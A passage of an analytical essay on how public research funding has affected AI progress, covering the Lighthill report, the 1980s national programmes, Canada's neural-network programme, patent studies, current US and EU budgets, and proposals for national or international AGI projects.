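Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the middle category was basic research with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. Donald Michie, who led much of the work at Edinburgh, defended it passionately and asked for more money for computers. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), his Edinburgh colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill because he valued AI mainly as a way to understand the mind.

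Agar argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the council had steered him before he began the survey. Lighthill's verdict therefore combined a finding about AI's progress with an opinion about what research is for, and someone who accepted every fact in the survey could still have wanted to fund the robot research.

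The harm done by the cuts is hard to measure. According to the overview in an online edition of the Lighthill report, British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the next attempt at a major effort came only in September 1982. Lighthill claimed that year that the upheaval had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. Britain did lose some researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton took his doctorate at Edinburgh under Longuet-Higgins in the 1970s, struggled to find a post in Britain and left for California, which hurt Britain much more than it hurt the field.

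The survey also had some influence in the United States. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the survey led the Pentagon to review the AI work of DARPA, its research agency, which then moved money from robotics to projects with a clear military use. But a 1969 law had already restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military purpose, so DARPA might have made much the same change without Lighthill's survey.

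### Four large programmes

Britain started spending on AI again largely because Japan's government announced a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. The Japanese budget below is from *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the British budget is from *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987), and the American figure is from the National Research Council. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

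| Programme | Years | Budget | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) | Logical reasoning on parallel computers |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Military machines that can see, plan and understand speech |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million | Joint research by companies and universities |
| Human Brain Project (European Union) | 2013–2023 | About €600 million | A computer simulation of the brain |

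Japan's Fifth Generation project employed about 100 young engineers and used logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, if the programmer enters that Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, along with a rule that defines a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Ana is Carla's grandmother. The planners expected computers to do useful work in law, genetics and language by making huge numbers of these inferences at once.

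The Fifth Generation engineers built most of what they had planned. The final machine had about 1,000 processors and ran some programs hundreds of times faster than a single processor could, according to *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, written by ICOT, the institute that ran the project. Bibel (1992), a German computer scientist whose own field was automated reasoning, was a sympathetic judge. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* praised the project for showing that logic could serve as one framework for both machines and software. Another reviewer, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought the institute had put too much effort into hardware and too little into the knowledge-processing software that was the original point, and that the first announcement had raised hopes no project could have met.

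Few people outside the project used the machines. Ordinary computers were improving quickly and cost far less, and faster inference did not solve the harder problem of having to write the rules by hand. The planners were right that AI would need parallel computers. But they presented theirs as an alternative to machines designed for arithmetic, and the parallel chips that run today's AI do arithmetic almost exclusively.

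ICOT did have a safeguard against poor planning. It planned each of the project's three stages in detail only at the end of the previous stage, and the budget depended on results. This let the engineers adjust their plans, but they never reconsidered the decision to use logic programming.

Under its Strategic Computing programme, DARPA promised three applications: a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that these were partly a way to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it foolish to name applications for technology that didn't exist yet. His director, Robert Cooper, was willing to name them, and he got the money from Washington.

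The programme shifted government funding for AI towards applied research. Between 1984 and 1988, federal spending on AI rose from $106 million to $274 million a year, and the share for applied work rose from 58% to 69%, according to the National Research Council. About 60% of the programme's own money was for industry, and most of the main contractors in software and AI were established defence companies. Private investors then funded expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and the costly computers that ran them. Cheaper general-purpose workstations soon ruined the market for those computers.

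The Army's vehicle could follow a road at low speed, but DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s and the Army never put the vehicle into service. DARPA also paid for related work at Carnegie Mellon University, where a small neural network learned to steer a van from examples of a person driving. This approach is much closer to how self-driving cars work now, but it was a minor part of a programme built around other methods.

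The British government set up the **Alvey programme** in response to what ministers called "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). Companies and universities worked together on "pre-competitive" research, which was at too early a stage for the companies to be rivals. AI was one of the programme's four technical areas, which also included chip design and software engineering. Alvey rebuilt some of the research that had shrunk after 1973, but it didn't rescue the industry. In 1990, the British electronics company STC sold 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker, to Fujitsu, which had taken part in Japan's Fifth Generation programme. Joint research was perhaps never likely to prevent this, since each company still had to find the money to turn the results into products.

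Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind Europe's Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and the way it was run. A mediation committee largely agreed with them, and Markram lost control the following year. By 2023 the project had produced detailed brain atlases, a shared computing service for researchers and two large machines with brain-inspired circuits, but no simulated human brain. Its leaders committed to a simulation before anyone knew enough about how brain cells connect, and they had too much say over who received the money.

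### Canada's small bet on neural networks

Hinton had moved to Canada by the time most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which receives public and private money, let him start a programme on neural networks with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and paid mainly for meetings and collaboration among a few dozen researchers, most of whom already had university salaries.

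In 2006, Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time. Six years later, Hinton and two of his students, one of them Sutskever, entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Their network's error rate was about 15%, while the next-best entry's was 26%. Within a few years most of the field had switched to deep learning.

This success is weak evidence that governments should make many small bets on unfashionable ideas, because people rarely write about small programmes that led nowhere. Patience doesn't guarantee success either. In 1984, an American industry consortium that had been set up partly in response to the Fifth Generation began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as logical rules. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, worked on it for almost forty years without achieving general AI.

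CIFAR's contribution is also uncertain. The network that won in 2012 didn't use the layer-by-layer method from 2006. It relied on graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games and on more than a million labelled photographs that another group had collected. A Swiss laboratory outside the Canadian programme had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with similar networks on similar chips. Without CIFAR, deep learning would probably still have arrived, perhaps a few years later and with fewer trained people ready to use it.

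Speech recognition followed a similar course with more American money. According to the National Research Council, James and Janet Baker became interested in the problem as students in 1970. Most of their rivals tried to give computers rules of English and information about the speaker, but the Bakers used the probability that particular words follow one another, an early relative of the next-word prediction in today's language models. They worked at a university with a large DARPA contract, then at IBM and at an Exxon subsidiary, and founded their own company in 1982. DARPA gave it the first of several contracts in 1986, and the company's dictation program for continuous speech went on sale in 1997. This method was unfashionable too, and a funder that expected a product within five years would have given up on it.

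The best argument for small bets is that they are cheap. If a programme like CIFAR's cost $5 million over ten years, the Strategic Computing budget would have paid for 200 of them. If each had only a 1% chance of a major success, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. However, the 1% is invented, and a government might not find 200 groups as good as Hinton's. Small programmes also can't replace large ones when the research requires expensive equipment, as much AI research now does.

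### A study of 42 countries

*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, provides the broadest statistical evidence. It compares inventors in countries that had a national AI policy with inventors in countries that adopted one later or never did, using about 1.6 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019 and the dates on which 42 countries introduced their first policies.

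Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in patenting rather than the number of patents. Suppose inventors in both groups initially average 1.00 patents a year. After one group's government adopts a policy, its average rises to 1.10, while the other group's rises to 1.21. The estimated effect is 1.10 / 1.21 − 1, or about −9%, even though both groups now produce more. The method assumes that patenting would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the policy.

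The actual estimate for the number of patents was also −9%. Average citations per patent from later patents, a rough measure of quality, were 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. But the share of novel patents, meaning that no other patent filed in the same year closely resembled them, rose by 2.8 percentage points from roughly a quarter. Novel patents were about 30% more likely than others to receive no citations, but also about twice as likely to be among the most cited 0.1%.

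Liu and colleagues interpret this as a "J-curve", in which output falls while inventors try riskier ideas, then recovers. Eight years after a policy began, patents in the most cited 1% had become more common than in the comparison group, though the total number of patents was still lower. The evidence for this recovery is thin, because only countries with a policy in 2011, such as the United States, had eight years of data.

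The shift toward novel work also seems too small to explain most of the dip in citations. Even if none of the extra novel patents had been cited, average citations per patent would have fallen by only about 3%, a tenth of the actual drop. Novel patents actually received slightly more citations on average than other patents. Liu and colleagues accept that novelty may not be the whole explanation. In several European countries, both output and novelty fell. Policies based on guidance and regulation were also associated with declines in both, while grants, investment and computing infrastructure were associated with more novel patents but fewer patents overall.

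The basic findings held up in several checks. They remained when the researchers excluded the United States, China or both, and patents outside AI showed no clear change. When the researchers assigned random starting dates to the policies, only about 3% of the trials produced a comparable fall in output. But countries don't adopt AI policies at random, and something else may have changed at the same time. The main comparison also treats a multibillion-dollar programme and a modest strategy document as equivalent.

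Patents are a poor measure of progress toward general AI. The sample ends three years before ChatGPT's release, and leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. In the United States, where patents disclose government funding, funded patents were more likely to be novel but less likely to be among the most cited 1%. American grants seem to have supported unusual ideas with fairly safe prospects, which were less risky than the research that policymakers promised.

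### What these cases mean for a new programme

Supporters of large programmes often cite Apollo instead. SCSP (2024), an American think tank, begins its case for more public research money with the programme, which cost $257 billion in today's dollars and put people on the Moon. But Apollo's engineers already had most of the science they needed, as the National Research Council points out, while Strategic Computing required basic discoveries that nobody could schedule. Apollo therefore shows that a government can fund very difficult engineering successfully, but it provides little evidence about how to bring about a basic discovery.

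The three programmes of the 1980s weren't independent tests either. Britain and the United States were reacting to Japan, and all three governments put much of their AI money into systems that reason with rules and knowledge supplied by people. That method was popular among experts at the time, and it disappointed everywhere at about the same time. The programmes' record is closer to one failed bet than to three, so it can't show that large programmes usually fail. It does show that money and expert agreement aren't enough when the method is wrong, and that a government that backs the most popular method may be making the same bet as everyone else.

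In 1982 nobody had a method that reliably improved with more computing power, so faster machines couldn't overcome the weaknesses of hand-written rules. Developers now have such a method, so the failures of the 1980s are a poor argument against public spending on chips to use it. Those failures give more reason for caution about a project like the one Marcus proposed in 2017, which would commit a large budget to one alternative to deep learning before anyone had shown that it worked.

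## How could public research funding speed progress?

Governments paid for much of the early research on AI, but companies now spend so much that public money makes little difference if it buys the same things. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). According to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research for the 2026 fiscal year, which is less than the four companies spend in a day and a half.

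This comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the companies' equipment serves paying customers. But if only a tenth of it supported research, that tenth would still be worth about 26 times the federal request. The companies may also have to slow their spending. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that they and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. Even if the companies halved their spending, governments would still spend far less.

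### The missing $32 billion

In 2021, a commission set up by Congress recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. SCSP repeated the target in January 2024, pointing out that the government spends about that much on biomedical research. That May, a bipartisan group of senators also called for at least $32 billion a year, as Çıtak (2024) reports in *Senate considers $32 billion yearly investment in artificial intelligence*.

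*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, puts federal spending on AI research in 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion, far below the target. CSIS describes this spending as non-military, but official totals for AI research include military agencies such as DARPA, so the civilian figure may be lower. Meeting the target would have taken about a sixth of all federal research money, which the Congressional Research Service estimated at $192.2 billion for 2025.

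The White House's 2027 budget request spares AI from major cuts and includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, according to GovExec (2026). But the same request would cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half, to $4 billion, George Mason University reports, though Congress could reject the cut. In the 2025 budget plans, the NSF had $494 million for core AI research, more than any other agency, according to Federal Budget IQ.

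The government is a much bigger customer than it is a research funder. Brookings finds that the Defense Department's AI contracts in 2026 have a potential value of $90.7 billion, a ceiling that the department may never reach. These contracts help finance developers, but they are mostly for products and services.

If the government had spent the full $32 billion on chips and data centres, it would have added only about 4% to the four companies' planned spending this year. The case for public research funding therefore depends mainly on work that companies neglect.

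### What companies leave undone

Suppose a research project costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of producing a method worth $100 billion to society. Its expected value is $5 billion, so society should want it. But if a company would keep only a tenth of that value because rivals would copy the method, it can expect only $500 million and will turn the project down. CSIS makes this argument for publicly funding research to make AI systems easier to understand and more secure. It also argues that public research creates knowledge that companies then build on, so it attracts private money instead of replacing it.

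CSIS's examples come mostly from decades when companies spent little on AI. An extra public dollar may speed progress less now, particularly if skilled researchers are scarce and grant recipients hire them away from other laboratories.

Data is a more convincing example. IFP, another think tank, argues in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence* that many useful scientific datasets go unused in government agencies and universities. Companies have little reason to organise data they can't sell. With public support, biologists spent decades adding protein structures to the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold. AlphaFold is a narrow system, but it clearly shows that public data can make AI research possible.

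### Has AI research become too narrow?

Many advocates of public funding argue that AI research has concentrated on deep learning, so governments should support other approaches. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this concentration in a large public archive of papers. They used software to sort the papers' summaries into more than 500 topics and then measured diversity in several ways. One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, is:

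diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of a field's work on topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the topics, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. If a field divides its work equally between two topics at a distance of 0.9, its diversity is 0.45, counting the pair in both orders. If one topic takes up 90% of the work, diversity falls to 0.16. An equal split between two similar topics, at a distance of 0.2, gives a diversity of 0.10.

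On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning took off, and levelled off from 2017. The pattern was similar when Klinger and colleagues selected papers or sorted topics in other ways. Deep learning therefore seems to have made the field more varied at first, as researchers tried it on new problems.

Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. These papers also received about twice as many citations, even after adjusting for topic and year, so they may have drawn other researchers toward the same subjects. But the difference between individual companies and universities was clear on only some measures. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft, although these estimates have wide margins of error. A government that wants more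 varied research may therefore gain little by funding the most famous universities.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of pairs of papers and found that computer science papers became steadily more alike between 2015 and 2025, while the similarity of mathematics and physics papers barely changed. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the study covers all of computer science. If papers on neural networks replace papers on databases, computer science becomes less varied even if AI research does not.

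Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from under 4% of the total in 2022 to 19% in 2025. The total more than doubled over the same period, from 8,733 to 19,800, so the number of papers on other topics nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,100. Many of those papers also used deep learning, so the count is weak evidence about research on radically different approaches.

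Whether the share or the number of researchers working on an unusual idea matters more depends on what limits its progress. The idea may need only 50 good people, however large the rest of the field is. But if its supporters have to compete with everyone else for chips and students, a falling share can still leave them with too few of both.

### When the machines don't suit the idea

Some ideas fail because the available machines run them badly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how an idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks were held back this way for decades. Researchers had most of the main components by 1989, but ordinary processors were poor at doing huge numbers of multiplications at once. Graphics chips were much better at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network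 that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

Chip designers now build for neural networks, which may put other methods at a disadvantage. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

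Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply be worse. The cost of finding out is a stronger reason for public funding. In 2020, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and manufacturers needed to expect that it would be used for at least three years. Few companies will take that risk for an unproven method, and few research grants are large enough. Yet $80 million is less than 3% of the annual federal request for AI research. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests a cheaper first step, writing software for new kinds of chips before they go on sale. This also gives manufacturers some evidence that people would buy them.

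### Twenty-one experts and $100 billion a year

In March 2009, researchers asked 21 people at a conference on general AI what difference $100 billion a year in funding would make. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that respondents doubted massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Their predicted dates moved by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, but some forms gave the figure as $1 billion because of a typing error.

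An earlier summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), gives their reasons. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Several expected so much money to slow the field down, since researchers would spend their time on administration and getting rich. Several wanted modest grants for many groups instead, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning. Goertzel and colleagues consider these doubts sincere, because the respondents stood to gain from more funding. That reasoning is fair for the total amount of funding, but many respondents would also have gained from spreading the money among small groups.

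Companies have since carried out a version of this experiment. They spend several hundred billion dollars a year, mostly on one family of methods, and AI has improved faster than the respondents expected. The respondents' median forecast was a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person. A language model passed a controlled version in 2025.

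However, the respondents' advice was probably right for 2009. As in the 1980s, nobody yet had a method that improved reliably with more money. No specific approach had strong support in the survey, and the most popular was probability theory. A crash programme would quite likely have backed the wrong method three years before deep learning's breakthrough.

### If scaling keeps winning

Supporters of scaling can reply that researchers have already found the right method. Large neural networks have replaced other methods in vision, speech and translation, and this autumn they helped to solve famous problems in mathematics. If more computing power will also fix their remaining weaknesses, funding for alternatives will mostly produce unnecessary methods.

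Private investors are already funding some alternatives. Sutskever's company raised $3 billion, slightly more than the whole federal request for AI research. In early 2026, LeCun's company AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs each raised about $1 billion to develop world models. Khanbayov and Kurban identify world models as a topic that may surge between 2026 and 2028, although only 27% of the topics their method flagged in the past later surged.

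Public grants for world models would therefore add little. The funding gap is larger for researchers who lack a famous name or whose work is decades from a product, longer than most investors will wait. Klinger and colleagues quote a profile of Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who hoped his approach would one day succeed as neural networks had, but thought it might take "another couple decades".

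Klinger and colleagues warn that government officials, like companies, may prefer technologies that promise results soon. Officials also know less about a proposal than the person who wrote it, so a researcher can present ordinary work as a bold alternative. How a government distributes the money determines how serious these problems are.

| Instrument | How it works | Bottleneck it could ease |
|---|---|---|
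| Research grants | Expert reviewers choose among proposals | Ideas and research staff |
| Shared public computing | Researchers apply for time on chips | Computing power outside companies |
| Programme managers | One expert chooses and directs a group of projects | Ideas |
| Focused research organisations | A full-time team builds one tool or dataset | Data and shared tools |
| Prizes | A sponsor pays whoever reaches a goal | Ideas |

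### Grants and public computing

Grants are the most common form of public research funding. They suit work that needs only a few people and little equipment, but they are slow. According to IFP, American researchers wait up to 20 months for a grant, and project leaders spend almost half their time on related paperwork. At the current pace of AI progress, a proposal to fix a weakness in today's models could be out of date before the money arrives.

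Britain is trying a more concentrated form of support, a government-backed laboratory for fundamental AI research. It is too new to have shown any effect. Its budget is tens of millions of pounds over several years, less than Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers in 2025, so it will have to attract people who value the freedom to pursue unusual ideas over the highest salary.

The evidence that grants produce new ideas is encouraging but limited. Canada's small programme for neural network research is the best-known success. In the study of 42 countries' AI policies, grants were associated with more novel patents but fewer patents overall.

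Shared computing helps researchers who have ideas but can't afford to test them. The NSF and its partners started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot has given hundreds of projects access to computing and data, much of it donated by companies. An official task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, far more than the pilot has received. *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Congress also provided $150 million in 2025 for an "American science cloud" at the Department of Energy. At $3 an hour per chip, that would rent about 5,700 advanced chips for a year, similar to the number in Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

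A few thousand chips can support many university experiments, but leading companies train models on far larger clusters. A university team could therefore wrongly reject a method that helps mainly large training runs. The number of projects a public machine supports also doesn't measure how much they sped up the field's progress. Funders could test that fairly by allocating some of the machine's time by lottery among good proposals, then comparing what the winners and losers discovered.

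### Programme managers and focused teams

DARPA hires programme managers for a few years and lets them choose projects, redirect them and stop those that fail. A manager can support an idea that most reviewers dislike. One American programme officer gave LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng $2 million for neural network research despite opposition from specialists in older image-recognition methods. By the officer's own account, they soon broke records in object recognition.

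Success stories like this are easy to collect, but they don't show how often managers choose badly. DARPA supported the Bakers' unfashionable work on speech recognition, but it also ran the Strategic Computing programme, which missed its main goals. How good the manager is probably matters more than how the agency is structured.

Britain copied much of DARPA's structure when it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023. ARIA's Scaling Compute programme has £42 million to look for ways to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold, including hardware that works very differently from today's chips. This is close to the kind of research Hooker's argument supports, and it could ease the shortages of both computing power and ideas. The programme hasn't yet produced a replacement for the chips that companies use.

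A focused research organisation is a temporary laboratory, typically with a few dozen staff, that builds one thing other researchers need. The work is too large for a university group, too unprofitable for a start-up and too dull for scientists who need to publish discoveries. IFP says small grants to individual professors are poorly suited to research with AI, which needs resources that universities often lack. A focused team is one way to provide them.

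The Lean Focused Research Organization, founded in 2023 with charitable money, improves Lean, the proof-checking program that OpenAI used for its Unique Games proof. Proof checkers can also grade a model's attempts automatically during reinforcement learning, so better checkers ease the shortage of training data in mathematics. Lean was already ten years old when the organisation started, which makes the team's contribution hard to measure.

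### What the ARC Prize bought

With a prize, the sponsor doesn't have to predict who will succeed. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024 with more than $1 million of private money. Its rules favour new ideas over bigger computers. Entrants' programs must solve hidden puzzles without internet access and on a small computing budget, and winners must publish their code.

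About 1,400 teams took part in the first year. If each worked for only 100 hours, the contest attracted about 70 years of full-time work for roughly $14,000 per year of work. The sponsors also didn't have to pay the grand prize if nobody reached the target. But the losing teams bore most of the cost, so a prize works less well for research that needs expensive equipment up front.

The publication rule also had a drawback. In 2024, the team with the highest score gave up the prize to keep its method secret. A company with a valuable idea may do the same, particularly if investors will pay more than the sponsor.

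The contest has produced some unusual ideas. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won its best paper award for a network of seven million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. The network beat several language models thousands of times its size on the older puzzles. No leading company is known to have built a general model this way. The large rises in general models' ARC-AGI scores came from companies that would have kept improving their models even without a prize.

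A public prize for general AI would need a target that a specialised program couldn't reach. A sponsor could require each entry to learn several unrelated types of task, and keep those types secret until the day of the test. Designing the test would be difficult, but the sponsor would pay the prize only if an entry succeeded.

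## Would one large national or international project be faster?

Some people would concentrate public money in one large project instead of spreading it across many groups through grants and prizes. Their models are the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb and CERN, the European physics laboratory. A rough calculation suggests that pooling the leading companies' chips and researchers could bring AI forward by six months to a year, but setting up the project could easily take that long. No government is known to be running a project of this size to build general AI.

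### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get general AI first. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) gives few details. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the goods they need a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence supplies. A customer with a DX rating would get a factory's only available transformer even if a customer without that rating had ordered first.

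The plan is less centralised than its name suggests. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. A DX rating wouldn't create new chips, and AI developers already buy most of the advanced ones, so the rating would mainly move chips from one developer to another. It would help more with transformers and gas turbines, which other industries also want.

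*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives a more detailed plan. It includes a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where SCSP expects faster permits and help from military engineers. A general would run the cluster, and a public bank would offer cheap loans for other infrastructure. SCSP also wants several "moonshots" at once, which it thinks the country can afford because general AI depends less on hardware than the space race did. That reasoning now looks doubtful, since the four largest technology companies expect to spend nearly three times the whole cost of Apollo on buildings and equipment this year.

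The government could also take direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. The government could in effect ban large training runs outside its own project, without nationalising any company, by taking all the computing power such runs need. Lawyers dispute whether it could do this in practice, especially without Congress or the courts.

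### A CERN for AI

The international project that Marcus proposed in 2017 would have concentrated money on one new approach to AI. CERN, by contrast, mainly centralises expensive machines. Most of the physicists who use them work for universities elsewhere, and the results are public. An AI laboratory could either hire researchers to build a particular system or run a huge computer for researchers with many different ideas.

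European supporters haven't settled on one of these. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* calls for a well-equipped laboratory with considerable freedom to build trustworthy AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she wanted to repeat CERN's success, but her main proposal was a set of very large data centres. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a Commission spokeswoman later told Swiss reporters that the reference to CERN was symbolic and didn't imply a role for Switzerland.

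### Shares instead of a state project

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy their shares. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. In one version, the host government would help a single company get far ahead, while in another, several companies would compete, much as they do now.

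Bostrom's main argument is about fairness. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, had equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of shares worldwide, which is slightly less unequal. But founders and early investors own large parts of AI companies, so ownership of those companies may be more concentrated than ownership of shares in general.

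His model has an advantage on speed because the companies already exist. He points out that international organisations are often slow and that agreeing on a new one could take a long time. The version with several companies would therefore change the pace of AI very little. The version with one favoured company could speed up that company but slow its rivals, so its effect on the whole field is hard to predict.

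### What governments have started

Several governments have announced projects with ambitious names, but most of these projects have narrower aims than general AI.

| Project | Aim | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | AI for science | Partly funded; Congress has yet to settle the 2027 budget | Operating, with 297 projects |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordination and advice | No research budget announced | Preparing a report |
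| RAISE (EU) | A network of AI researchers | €107 million for a pilot | Pilot phase |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (EU) | One large language model | A year of supercomputer time | Winner chosen |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Up to seven very large data centres | About €3 billion pledged by national governments | Accepting bids |
| BAAI and BIGAI (China) | General AI | State support | Operating |

President Trump compared the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project when he created it in November 2025. But his order (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025) is about applying AI to fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. The Department of Energy is building a platform that connects supercomputers, scientific data and specialised models. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*,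 2026). This could be very valuable without bringing general AI much closer, though better scientific data might help developers train general models.

Genesis has many projects, but its budget is uncertain. The 297 figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, but they might have spent some of that on research anyway. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to models. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both houses of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion the White House had requested for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow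 about $468 million for Genesis across three offices. In April, the department's chief of staff had said it was hard to define how much money the mission needed, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, isn't building AI either. Trump had just told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, so the name is weak evidence of the group's aims. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* says that officials and AI companies discussed outside audits and an independent oversight committee when they met in early December.

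The European Commission envisioned RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a "CERN for AI", according to EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), but in practice it is a virtual institute that connects existing ones. Its €107 million pilot began in November 2025. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* mentions another €600 million for access to the gigafactories, none of which exists yet. In June 2026 the Commission was still looking for members of RAISE's academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Max Reddel, quoted in the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*, says the strategy behind RAISE tries to do too much at once. He thinks Europe should choose between computing power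 for academics, an agency like DARPA and a laboratory with its own leading researchers.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is closer to a single project to build a powerful model. In June, the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages. The model is meant to have 400 billion parameters, a little over twice as many as GPT-3. The consortium can use up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* points out that the EU has no fallback if the only winner fails.

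That 2.5% is small by commercial standards. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), the German research ministry expects each gigafactory to have over 100,000 AI chips, and bidders must provide at least three to four times as many as Europe's largest existing AI centres have. This suggests that those centres have about 25,000 to 33,000 chips each. Even if all 12 shared supercomputers were that large, 2.5% of their capacity would be about 10,000 chips, fewer than the 13,800 in a data centre for which the French company Mistral has arranged financing.

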